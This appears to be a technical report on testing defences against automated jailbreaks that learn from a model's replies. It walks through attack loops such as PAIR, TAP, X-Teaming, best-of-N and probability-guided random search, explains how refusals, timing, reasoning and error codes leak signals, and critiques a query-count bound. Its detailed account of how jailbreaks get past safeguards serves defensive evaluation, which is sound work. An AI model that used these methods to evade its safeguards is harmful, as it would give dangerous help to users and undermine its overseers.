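# Testing defences against automated jailbreaks that learn from a model's responses

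## How an attack learns from a model's responses

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help that its safety training or safeguards should have prevented. People write many jailbreaks by hand, through trial and error, and software can do the same search faster. It sends the model a prompt, uses the reply to write a better prompt, and repeats. This kind of feedback-driven attack needs only an account and a way to send messages, with no inside knowledge of the model. Defenders have tried refusals that reveal less, harmless replies that look like successful jailbreaks, and detectors that look for the search itself. An evaluator has to test whether any of these works in a given system, but a defence may look strong only because the attacks in the test were weak.

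Definitions of a jailbreak share a basic meaning but differ in scope. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as an attack by the system's own user that aims to circumvent restrictions on the model's output. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released that July, uses the word for prompts that get round the model's refusal training. Anthropic, writing about its Claude Fable 5 model, uses it for unusual prompting that bypasses the safeguards. Anthropic's wider definition suits a tester better, because a user who wants a harmful answer has to get past all the safeguards.

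An attack usually has to get past several defences. The developer first trains the model to recognise and decline harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a framework for comparing attacks and defences, classes this as a model-level defence because it changes the model itself. Other defences filter what goes into or comes out of the model. An input guard is a separate classifier that checks the prompt and can block it before the model answers. An output guard checks the answer and can block it before the user sees it. Mazeika and colleagues describe filtering as the most widely used defence in production, but they recommend pairing it with safety training, since a jailbroken model may help to disguise its output from the filter.

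OpenAI protects GPT-5.6 with several layers of safeguards. Besides training the models, it runs classifiers on the internal activity of the two larger ones. These classifiers can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI also scans certain conversations in real time and looks for unsafe patterns that only show up across many conversations. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth and describes its purpose as limiting the damage when one safeguard fails.

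Testers normally target the whole system, including the model and its safeguards. In its own jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI attacks the model without the full set of production safeguards, in order to measure a single layer. A good score is evidence about the model's training, but neither a good nor a poor score shows how often a customer using the finished product could get a harmful answer.

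### The attack loop

A feedback-driven attack has three working parts, which NIST lists as an attacker model, a target and a judge. The attacker model is a language model that writes the prompts. The judge, which may be a model, a classifier or a person, decides whether a reply counts as a successful jailbreak. For one harmful request, the loop runs as follows:

1. **Propose.** The attacker model writes a candidate prompt.
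2. **Query.** The software sends the prompt to the target and collects the reply.
3. **Score.** The judge reads the reply and marks it as a success or a failure, or gives it a grade.
4. **Revise.** After a failure, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, and writes a new candidate.

The loop ends when the attack succeeds or runs out of queries. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) gave the loop this four-step form in an attack named PAIR. It matters for defence that PAIR's attacker model uses the full history of the search, while the target receives each new prompt with no record of the earlier ones.

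A harmless puzzle shows how much replies can speed up a search. Suppose a filter blocks any message that contains a secret word, which the sender knows is on a list of 1,024. The filter replies only "blocked" or "allowed". Trying the words one at a time takes about 512 messages on average. The sender can instead put half the list in the first message, use the reply to work out which half contains the word, and split that half in the same way. Repeating this finds the word in ten messages, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024.

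Even with the same secret word and rule, a different kind of reply changes how much the sender can learn. If the filter names the word it objected to, one message containing the whole list is enough. If it always answers "allowed" and quietly discards the messages it blocks, the sender learns nothing from the replies. A sender who knew the puzzle's rule could also prepare ten messages in advance that would identify the word, but nobody has such a rule for what a language model will refuse. A jailbreak search is also harder than the puzzle because getting a prompt past the filter is no use unless the model then gives the harmful help.

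The alternative to a loop is a fixed prompt list. The tester prepares the prompts in advance, sends them all and counts the successes. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) compared the two approaches on seven language models, with a cap of 2,000 queries. The non-adaptive attack kept paraphrasing a starting request until something worked. The adaptive attacks used what the model returned to choose the next attempt, and needed far fewer queries. Some of that gap may exist because the adaptive methods were also different search algorithms. But the feedback itself seems to have helped, because exposing the model's internal scores as well as its text sped up the adaptive attacks but not the paraphrasing attack, which never used the scores.

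A fixed list of prompts therefore cannot test a defence whose only purpose is to make refusals less informative. The prompts do not change in response to refusals, so the result will be the same with the defence on or off.

### What the attacker can see

Tests differ in how much access they give the attacker. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). It can use the weights to compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. Few real attackers have white-box access to a commercial model. The main reason to test with it anyway, which NIST gives, is to learn how the system performs in the worst case. Anyone can get this access to a model whose weights are public, and attacks developed on such models sometimes work on closed ones too.

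An attacker with score-level access does not have the model's weights but receives numbers with each reply, such as the probability the model gave to each word or a guard's confidence that a prompt is harmful. These scores help the attacker search because they show small improvements. If a change to a prompt lowers the guard's confidence from 0.98 to 0.91, the prompt still fails, but the attacker knows to try similar changes.

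An attacker with black-box access can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but cannot see its weights, gradients or internal scores. An ordinary customer of a chat product has this kind of access. Papers on image classifiers often use the term more loosely to include attackers who see scores, so a claim of "black-box robustness" needs checking against the actual set-up. Even with strict black-box access, an attacker may learn a good deal from a refusal written in prose.

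The least feedback an attacker can usefully learn from is a single bit, "blocked" or "allowed". *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can be enough for an automated search to succeed. Its attack used only flagged-or-not replies to guide the search against the guards. It found universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many different harmful requests, against safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had in service.

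### The measures and the test set

The headline number in most tests is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an attack succeeds within its query budget. The query budget is the number of calls to the target that the attack may make. For a test with *M* requests and a budget of *B* calls for each,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(B)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_j(B),$$

where *s<sub>j</sub>(B)* is 1 if the attack obtains a jailbreak for request *j* in at most *B* calls, and 0 otherwise. Letting the same attack run longer can only raise this number or leave it where it was, so an ASR without a budget means little.

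Some studies count successful attempts rather than requests. Mazeika and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) as the percentage of test prompts that draw out the harmful behaviour. Suppose an attack makes 20 attempts at each of 100 requests and succeeds exactly once on 40 of them. The rate is 2% per attempt and 40% per request. The per-request rate is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience.

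Such a test uses a judge to guide the search during the attack, and again afterwards to decide which results count towards the ASR. Mazeika and colleagues warn against using the same judge for both, because an attack optimised against a judge may produce responses that the judge scores as harmful but that are not.

A defence can get a low ASR by blocking everything, so ASR needs to be read alongside the false positive rate (FPR), the share of legitimate queries that the defence blocks. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity guards, Anthropic says that they block a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests out of caution, and that this margin is wider than for earlier models. Fable 5's biology guards also caught many ordinary users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update cut "fallbacks", where the system hands a biology question to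 a less capable model, by about 85% in the company's own tests. This figure is not an FPR, because a fallback is milder than a block and some fallbacks were presumably justified, but it suggests how much legitimate use a cautious guard can catch.

To compute an ASR, the tester also needs harmful requests to try. HarmBench supplies a standard set of 510 harmful behaviours, meaning things a model should not do on request. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents it as a standardised benchmark. Mazeika and colleagues summarised the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies and used the summary to write the behaviours by hand. The behaviours cover seven areas: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violation, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activity, and general harm.

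The behaviours also differ in form. Two hundred are self-contained text requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material, 100 come with a supporting passage of text, and 110 come with an image. Requests about a specific passage or image are hard to answer with a search engine, and a model adds little danger when it only repeats what a search engine would return. A tester who cares about real harm may therefore learn more from requests with attached material than from self-contained text requests.

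HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and its rules forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the test portion. It also fixes details that earlier papers had not standardised, such as the length of reply that the tester lets the model generate. Mazeika and colleagues found that this length could shift the ASR by up to 30% under older scoring methods, so they set it at 512 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). HarmBench contains no legitimate requests, so measuring an FPR requires a separate collection. It has also been public since February 2024, so its contents could have ended up in the training data of a model or guard despite the rules.

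### The same problem in image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, met this problem some years before it became pressing for chatbots. An attacker can often change the label a classifier gives by altering the picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Early attacks mostly relied on gradients or confidence scores, and some defences worked by making those signals useless.

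The attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) uses only the classifier's final label. It starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it in small random steps towards the original, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. The resulting pictures are about as close to the originals as those from the best gradient-based attacks of the time, but the attack needs many more calls to the classifier. On one standard network it needed about 1.2 million, while a leading gradient-based method needed 16,000 calls and as many gradient computations.

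The researchers then tested the label-only attack on defensive distillation, a way of retraining a classifier that had cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Other researchers had already shown that the retraining lowered this rate by making the gradients vanish, and that it left the classifier about as easy to fool as before. The label-only attack does not use gradients, so it still succeeded. On handwritten digits, it needed only slightly larger changes than on an undefended classifier. On small colour photographs, the squared size of the change more than doubled, but it was so small to begin with that the defence still gave little protection.

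In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how much harder an attack becomes when information is hidden from the attacker. They attacked one classifier under three conditions, each time trying to make it give a particular wrong label.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
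| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last row comes from 100 pictures and the others from 1,000, so its success rate is less certain. Hiding the scores made the attack need more than 200 times as many queries, but it still succeeded nine times in ten. The extra queries are a real obstacle if the attacker has to pay for them. Ilyas and colleagues put the price of a million queries to one commercial image service at about $2,400. Later defences for image classifiers also tried to detect attacks by their many similar queries. But by 2025 NIST had reported that newer black-box attacks on classifiers typically needed fewer than 1,000 queries. Those attacks did not all face the same task, so the two query counts are not directly comparable, though the downward trend is clear enough.

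NIST also observes that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger ones. When a defence lowers the ASR, the evaluator therefore has to ask whether it removed the weakness, made it slower to find, or only hid it from the attacks in the test. Testing with a larger query budget can reveal a weakness that is only slower to find. It would have done little against defensive distillation, which left the gradient-based attacks no signal to follow, so that finding the weakness took a different kind of attack.

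## Listing what each response tells an attacker

The label alone was enough to guide attacks on image classifiers, and a language model's response reveals much more. Besides the text, it comes with codes and timings, and sometimes with probabilities or the model's reasoning. Before testing a less informative refusal, an evaluator needs to list everything else the customer receives.

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) propose a format for such a list, which they call an interface profile. It covers what the customer can send or set, what the provider does to the model's output before delivering it, and what the customer gets back. They designed it for distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers, but it also applies to jailbreaks because both kinds of attacker use the same interface.

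An experiment by Libon and colleagues shows how much one item on the list can matter. They retested a defence that subtly degrades a model's answers so that copies trained on them perform worse. In the original test, the defence cut the copy's accuracy by about 40%. The copy recovered almost all of its accuracy when they allowed the attacker more queries and let it write the opening of each reply, a feature some providers offer.

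Interfaces also change. According to Libon and colleagues, many providers have restricted access to token probabilities, which were once widely available. OpenAI and Anthropic show only summaries of some models' reasoning. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic no longer lets users write the start of the model's reply. The evaluator should therefore record the product and date in the inventory, and redo it when the interface changes.

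### Building the inventory

To build the list, the evaluator can use an ordinary customer account to send a small set of requests, including harmless ones, borderline ones, and ones that reliably trigger each safeguard. The evaluator repeats each request several times and saves the complete response, including the parts that a chat window does not display. The provider's internal logs show which safeguard acted each time. Any difference in what the customer receives that corresponds to a difference in the logs is a signal, even if nobody intended it.

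| Signal | Who needs it | What an attacker may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | Every user | Whether the prompt worked, or came close |
| Refusal wording | Users who want to rephrase a legitimate request | Which rule the prompt broke |
| Token probabilities | Developers diagnosing problems in their products | Whether a small change brought the model closer to answering |
| Visible reasoning | Users checking an answer, and staff monitoring the model | How the model weighed the request, and sometimes what the answer left out |
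| Which safeguard fired | The provider's safety staff and evaluators | Which layer stopped the prompt |
| Timing | Users watching a reply appear, and engineers tracking delays | Which layer stopped the prompt, and how the provider runs the model |
| Error codes | Software deciding whether to try again | Whether a safeguard or a technical fault caused the block |

The text of an answer can reveal information unrelated to its topic. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) reports tests in which small open models held a secret PIN while writing about something else. Each PIN had 10,000 possible values. The researchers recovered four of six PINs exactly from Qwen3-8B's writing, one of six from a second model's and none from a third's. To analyse the text, they needed a copy of the model that wrote it, which an attacker on a closed commercial system would not have.

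Defenders who make refusals less informative are trying to change what an attacker can learn from the wording. *FORK* (2026) develops a guardrail specifically against attackers who read every refusal.

A model's visible reasoning can reveal information that its final answer leaves out. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether models would disclose other people's protected records. Across four families of models, between 3% and 49% of complete replies revealed protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Switching on reasoning in one model, Qwen3 8B, reduced the share of final answers that leaked from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked in the reasoning, the answer or both. These were privacy failures rather than jailbreaks, but a judge that reads only final answers could similarly miss harmful help in the reasoning.

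A provider can hide the reasoning from customers, but *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) points out that people may still reach it through stored logs and the tools staff use for monitoring, debugging and review. Hiding it from customers can also fail, as *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) showed by recovering reasoning that providers had concealed.

Customers rarely need to know which safeguard fired, but evaluators do, because they may otherwise credit a guard with refusals that came from the model. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of this problem, a text-only guard blocked 100 harmful requests but missed all of them when they arrived through a channel it did not read. A guard that covered both channels blocked 99 of the 100 through either channel. Whether the text-only guard's misses led to harm depended on what the model would have done without a guard, so the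 researchers insist on also testing the model alone.

Some blocks result from technical faults rather than from the prompt. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops coding assistants from leaking confidential data. The filter blocks a prompt whenever its classifier times out, loses its connection or returns something unreadable. Counting these faults as refusals lowers the measured ASR and raises the measured FPR, even though these blocks don't reflect the filter's ability to detect violations. The filter also labels each block with a category for logs, analytics and alerts. The operator can use the label for these purposes without showing it to the person who sent the prompt.

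Response timing is an easily overlooked source of information for an attacker. In *Leaky Language Models*, Majidi, Mireshghallah and Taram (2026) used only token arrival times to work out details of how remote services ran their models, including whether a provider used speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up replies. Timing could also weaken a fixed refusal, which uses the same short message whatever the reason for the block. If an input guard blocks at once and an output guard blocks only after the model has started writing, the delay may show which of them acted.

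### Measuring the leak in bits

Most of these signals are useful to somebody, so a defender would like to know how much each one helps an attacker. Kaneko and Baldwin propose measuring all of them in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Let *T* be something that the attacker wants to know, and let *Z* be everything that the attacker sees in one reply. The leak is the amount by which the reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty about *T*, on average:

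$$I(Z;T)=H(T)-H(T\mid Z)$$

Here *H(T)* is the uncertainty before the reply, in bits, and *H(T | Z)* is the average uncertainty left after it. A reply unrelated to *T* leaks 0 bits. A reply that always settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question leaks 1 bit. If the reply points to the right answer 56% of the time, it leaks about 0.01 bits.

Kaneko and Baldwin use this quantity to derive a minimum number of queries, *N*, for an attacker who wants to identify *T* with a chance of error no greater than ε:

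1. Let *I* be the leak from the most revealing query that the attacker could send. One reply then reveals at most *I* bits about *T*.
2. Replies may repeat one another, but together they cannot reveal more than the sum of their separate maximums. So *N* replies reveal at most *N* × *I* bits.
3. Kaneko and Baldwin take it that the attacker needs at least log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits to reach the desired accuracy.
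4. It follows that *N* × *I* must be at least log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε). Dividing by *I* gives

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

For an error rate of 1%, ε is 0.01 and log<sub>2</sub>(100) is about 6.64. The minimum is about 7 queries at 1 bit per query, 66 at 0.1 bit and 664 at 0.01 bit. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100, to 0.01%, only doubles the minimum, while cutting the leak per query by the same factor multiplies the minimum by 100.

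The search for a secret word among 1,024 is consistent with the formula. Each "blocked" or "allowed" reply revealed one bit, so the formula gives a minimum of seven messages, and the search took ten.

*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (MBZUAI, 2025) multiplies the leak per query by the number of queries a provider allows per hour to get the attacker's maximum rate of progress. With a leak of 0.1 bits and a limit of 100 queries an hour, an attacker could gain up to 10 bits an hour, more than the 6.64 bits in the example. The provider could lower the limit or withhold a signal. The calculation must use the attacker's total query rate, because an attacker with five accounts has five times the allowance.

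### What happened when models revealed more

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relationship when they compared adaptive and non-adaptive attacks on seven models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks aimed to jailbreak the model, extract its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), or recover text that the researchers had made the model forget. The four disclosure settings were answer text alone, text with token probabilities, text with visible reasoning, and text with both.

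Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the leak in each setting and plotted it against the number of queries the attack needed, using logarithmic scales on both axes. If doubling the leak halves the queries, the points lie along a line with a slope of −1. The average slopes for the seven models ran from −0.97 to −1.03 for the adaptive attacks, and from −0.32 to 0.26 for the non-adaptive paraphrasing attack. The researchers write that none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1, but their table shows an exception for DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.039). With this many tests, one such result could easily be chance.

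The adaptive attacks needed about a thousand queries when responses included only the answer text, about a hundred when they also included token probabilities, and a few dozen when they included the full reasoning.

Reducing the randomness of the models' output also lowered the estimated leak, and the attacks then needed more queries. The least random settings were outside the range that providers normally use, and the MBZUAI researchers acknowledge that such settings can make a model's writing repetitive and dull.

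Showing an attacker more plausibly makes an attack faster, and the gaps between the settings are large. The slope of −1 is weaker support for the theorem than it looks, because the researchers used the reply itself to determine whether an attempt had succeeded. If 1% of attempts succeed, anyone could predict an attempt's outcome correctly 99% of the time without seeing the reply, so the reply can provide at most 0.08 bits of information about the outcome. When successes are rare, the measured leak must therefore be small and the number of queries will be large, even if the attacker learns nothing from its failures. This cannot fully explain the slope, since the paraphrasing attack did not produce the same one, but it may account for part of the pattern.

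The jailbreak counts also depend on a lenient judge. A jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply for any kind of harm. The classifier can flag a reply that gives no useful help, so an attacker who wanted such help would probably have needed more queries.

### Whether the bound applies to jailbreaks

The error in the proof is the claim that the attacker always needs log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits. An evenly balanced yes-or-no question has only one bit of uncertainty, so one clear reply settles it, but the formula gives a minimum of 7 bits for an error rate of 1%.

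Weak clues produce the same problem. Suppose each reply independently points to the right answer 56% of the time. An attacker who keeps a tally and stops when one answer is 20 ahead of the other would be right more than 99% of the time, after an average of about 165 replies. The formula gives a minimum of 640. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a correct minimum of about 0.92/*I* for a balanced yes-or-no question at this error rate, which is one-seventh of the published figure.

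The formula is safe when *T* has many possible values. For an error rate of 1%, a more detailed version in the same paper supports it once *T* has about 211 equally likely values. For a four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 possible values, the detailed version gives a minimum of 122 queries at 0.1 bit per query, compared with 66 from the simple formula. The theory therefore suits attacks that extract a PIN or a system prompt. When *T* is whether a jailbreak attempt succeeds, it has only two possible values.

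The definition of *T* is also somewhat confused. In the theorem it is a fixed fact, such as a PIN, that becomes clearer with each reply, but in the set-up it is the outcome of an individual query, which the attacker works out from the reply. One version of Kaneko and Baldwin's paper adds that outcomes are independent from one query to the next. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, omits that statement but still computes *T* from the reply. If outcomes were independent, the attacker could learn nothing about the next prompt from one that failed, and clues would not accumulate.

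Even if these points were fixed, the bound would not guarantee a minimum number of attempts for a jailbreak, because the theorem is about inferring a hidden fact and a jailbreaker has to find an input that works. A refusal may show for certain that a prompt failed without bringing the attacker any closer to one that succeeds. An attacker can also succeed without learning anything. If one prompt in 20 works, someone who ignores every reply has a 99% chance of success within 90 independent attempts, even though the formula gives an infinite minimum when the leak is zero. A universal jailbreak found on another system might work on the first attempt.

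Even where the bound holds, it does not predict how many queries an attack will need. Kaneko and Baldwin describe their bounds as "purely theoretical lower limits". The label-only attack on an image classifier typically needed millions of queries, even though a label can carry a bit or more of information. MBZUAI adds that the leak estimates leave out timing and caching (the reuse of stored results), and that a high theoretical bound gives little assurance if the system's moderation classifier is weak. The formula is therefore a poor basis for choosing a rate limit or a query budget for a jailbreak test. The experiment's comparison of token probabilities and visible reasoning is more useful, because it suggests which signals to examine first.

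### Relying on secrecy

Withholding signals is a kind of secrecy, and security researchers have long been wary of depending on secrecy, which they call "security by obscurity". In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used."

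*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) applies this history to AI. The paper accepts that hiding how a system works can help, because an attacker first has to find out, but objects to using secrecy as the main protection. Secrecy can create a false sense of security, and outsiders are less able to find and report flaws in a system they cannot examine.

Keeping information out of individual replies doesn't require keeping a system's design secret. Many websites show the same error message for an unknown username and a wrong password, so nobody can use the login page to find out who has an account. This works even if the website's code is public. A provider could likewise publish how its safeguards work and still send every blocked user the same refusal.

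The newest argument against obscurity is a game-theory model in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026). It models people who look for flaws in computer systems, some to report them and others to exploit them. Each person chooses a system to examine, and skilled people are more likely to find its flaw first. In the model, only closed systems take resources to examine. Attackers also tend to gain more from a flaw than good-faith researchers do.

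Suppose examining a closed system costs 30, and finding a flaw is worth 20 to a researcher and 100 to an attacker. The researcher won't look, but the attacker may still think it worth trying. Park and Park prove that attackers are more likely to find the flaw first in a closed system than in an open one if enough people are searching and very large rewards are more common among attackers.

This model fits secrecy about design better than it fits uninformative refusals, because it includes the cost of examining a system but not how much each reply reveals. Some of the effect may carry over, since a fixed refusal makes a system harder to examine for outside researchers as well as attackers. A provider can offset this by paying researchers or promising not to sue them, both of which Park and Park count as forms of openness. It could also show trusted testers which safeguard fired while customers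 see only the fixed refusal.

In the model, the benefit of openness depends on someone fixing the flaws that researchers report, but jailbreaks may be harder to fix. Hall and colleagues mention other writers who compare AI to biosecurity because vulnerabilities are hard to repair in both. If a jailbreak still works months after a researcher reports it, being first to find it is worth less to the defender, and publishing the details is riskier. Hall and colleagues also note that people can game a measure once they know it, so revealing exactly what a guard optimises for could make it less useful. They know of no good parallel to this problem in security research. Even so, they think openness about such measures has important benefits, because outsiders cannot fully analyse a system without knowing them.

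Uninformative replies seem worth having as one layer of defence. If they force an attacker to send more queries, the attack costs more and a monitor has more chances to notice it. To see how much a system depends on them, an evaluator can run the same attack twice with the same query budget, first showing the attacker only what a customer sees and then revealing the hidden signals too. If the attack success rate is low in the first run and high in the second, the protection comes mostly from concealment, and a leak through timing or an error code could remove it.

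## Choosing which attacks to run

Hiding a signal can hinder only attacks that use it, so an evaluator needs to know what feedback each published attack uses. A good test includes attacks that the defence should disrupt and at least one that it should not affect. If a less informative refusal appears to stop an attack that doesn't use refusals as feedback, something else must have changed, such as how many prompts the system blocks.

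Many published success rates for these attacks are out of date because they come from 2023 and 2024 models that developers have since replaced. Comparisons within one study are still useful because they show how different attacks perform on the same target.

### Attacks that learn nothing from failure

An attacker needs no feedback from the target to reuse a prompt that worked on another model. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) took 42 prompts that had jailbroken GPT-4 Turbo and tried them on other models. Thirty-four worked on GPT-4o and six on Claude 3 Opus.

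In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to the form of a request, keeping it readable, and sent one version after another until a reply contained harmful help. The attack needs a judge that can recognise success, but failed attempts, including any reasons given for a refusal, do not influence later ones.

Hughes and colleagues tested best-of-N jailbreaking on 159 HarmBench requests and checked every apparent success by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help for 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once, unaltered. The figure rose to 41% with up to 100 variations of each request and to 78% with up to 10,000. These rates are from 2024, but they show how much an attack can gain just by trying more variations.

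Some of that success comes from randomness in the target model's responses. When Hughes and colleagues resent a successful prompt, it produced a harmful response only about 20% of the time, so one refusal when retesting a reported jailbreak doesn't show that the problem is fixed. Randomly changing the prompt also contributed. Over 500 tries on three models, it made the attack 3.5 to 22 times as successful as repeatedly sending the original request.

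*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a large number of tries means little unless the tries differ. The differences can come from the prompts, or from randomness in the target or its defence. Sending the same prompt 1,000 times to a system that always gives the same reply is equivalent to sending it once.

Best-of-N can be expensive to run at full length, so a tester may want to estimate the result from a shorter run. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to predict the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 tries, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts assume that success follows a simple power law, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that it does not follow one cleanly. An evaluator who needs the success rate at a large number of tries should run the attack that many times if possible.

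### Attacks that read the replies

PAIR is the standard example of an attack that learns from replies, but its usual set-up relies on feedback less than one might expect. Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate searches for each harmful request, with at most three prompts per search, for a maximum of 90 calls. Within a search, jailbreaks were most likely on the first or second prompt. The attacker model writes the first prompt before it has seen any reply, so feedback plays no part in a success on that prompt. Longer searches brought diminishing returns, and very long ones did worse because the attacker model began to repeat itself.

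In this form, PAIR mostly makes many fresh starts and revises each at most twice. Its success rate may therefore change little against a less informative refusal, even if that refusal deprives the attacker model of useful information. An evaluator can look for the effect by reporting first-prompt successes separately from later ones, because only the later ones could have benefited from a reply.

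TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, extends PAIR into a branching search. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes several revisions of each surviving prompt.
2. A judge discards revisions that have drifted away from the harmful request, before the target sees them.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the judge scores the answers.
4. If none succeeds, the prompts with the highest scores go forward to the next round.

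Mehrotra and colleagues tested the attack's parts separately on 50 requests to GPT-4 Turbo. The full attack succeeded on 84% of them, using an average of 22.5 calls to the target. Without branching it succeeded on 48%, even though they repeated it 40 times and counted any success. Without early discarding it succeeded on 72% and needed an average of 55.4 calls. Early discarding uses no information from the target, so a defender cannot interfere with it by changing the target's replies.

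The same researchers also came close to testing a fixed refusal. They put Llama Guard, a small open guard model, behind each target and replaced every reply it flagged with the same short refusal. On GPT-4o, the average number of calls rose from 16.2 to 50.0, but TAP succeeded about as often (96% with the guard and 94% without). On GPT-4, the number of calls hardly changed, and success fell from 90% to 84%.

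The guard both blocked harmful answers and hid information, so these results cannot show how much the uniform wording contributed. The model's own refusals also kept their original wording. Still, the GPT-4o result shows the risk of setting the call limit too low. A tester who chose 20 calls because that was enough for the undefended model could have concluded that the guard stopped the attack when it only delayed it.

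### Attacks that unfold over a conversation

PAIR and TAP send each new prompt in a fresh conversation, whereas *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) spreads an attack over several messages in the same conversation. A planner model writes several different plans for reaching the harmful request. The attacker model follows one plan, reading the conversation so far before it writes each message. A judge scores every reply, and if the score drops, another component rewrites the attacker's message and tries again.

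In this kind of attack, the target's replies guide the attacker model and become part of the target's next input. A fixed refusal could therefore interrupt the conversation as well as withhold information. A detector that checks only the latest message may miss an attack whose individual messages look harmless.

By default, X-Teaming tries 10 plans of up to seven messages, for a maximum of 70 calls per request. Successful conversations took about four messages. The headline result, 96% success against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came from runs with 50 plans of up to 10 messages, for a maximum of 500 calls.

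An X-Teaming experiment gives some of the better evidence that feedback saves queries. On a small open model with extra safety training, 10 plans without rewriting succeeded on 70.7% of requests. Allowing up to two rewrites after a drop in score raised this to 97.6%. The rewrites counted towards the same limit of seven messages, so the maximum number of calls stayed the same. Forty plans without rewriting also reached 97.6%, but with up to four times as many calls.

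The percentages fit a test set of only 41 requests, so rewriting raised the number of successes from 29 to 40. The number fell to 37 with three or four rewrites allowed, which suggests how much these results may vary by chance. Rahman and colleagues did not compare rewriting in response to the score with rewriting at random, so part of the gain may come from trying a message again.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested X-Teaming and four other conversational attacks under the same limits. With at most 10 calls and no restarts, X-Teaming's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 57% to 32%. Crescendo, an attack that moves gradually from harmless questions towards the harmful request, stayed at about 24%. X-Teaming's lead therefore depends heavily on how much searching the tester allows.

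Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts between the attacks. The part that writes the prompts made the largest difference, while rewriting failed messages and deciding when to retry mattered less. Crescendo and X-Teaming, which had the strongest results under common limits, write each message after reading the replies so far, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues think better use of the replies may explain the stronger results, although the attacks also differ in other ways. An attack that combined Crescendo's prompt writing with X-Teaming's rules for rewriting and retrying beat both originals on 19 of 21 targets. That makes the combination a better choice than either original for an evaluator with time for only one conversational attack.

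### Attacks that need token probabilities

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses token probabilities to guide a random search. The search randomly changes part of a prompt and keeps the change if the target becomes more likely to begin its reply with agreement. It can therefore make progress while the target is still refusing. It runs for up to 10,000 steps and can restart if it gets stuck.

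Hiding the probabilities stops this search, because the software can no longer tell which changes to keep, but other attacks can still succeed. Claude models did not reveal token probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues either wrote the beginning of the model's reply themselves or reused prompts from another model. They reported success on all 50 test requests for every Claude model they tried, though their judge made several errors on one of the models.

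Those rates are historical, and Anthropic's newer models no longer let users write the start of a reply. But as with defensive distillation, a test of a defence that hides a signal should also include attacks that do not need that signal.

A high success rate does not show that an attack needed the probabilities. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers' handwritten prompt worked for all 50 requests without any search. Attacks can also improve gradually without numerical scores, as Boundary Point Jailbreaking does against guards that reveal only whether they flagged an input.

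### What a better judge adds

The attacker chooses the judge, so a provider can affect the judge only through the replies it reads. In most attacks the judge returns a single score. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack called JSB, whose judge instead estimates whether the target refused or complied, and how relevant, specific and complete each reply was. JSB runs several searches in parallel. The attacker model works on the weaker qualities of any reply that is better than earlier ones. When a search stalls, it changes strategy or restarts from the best result so far.

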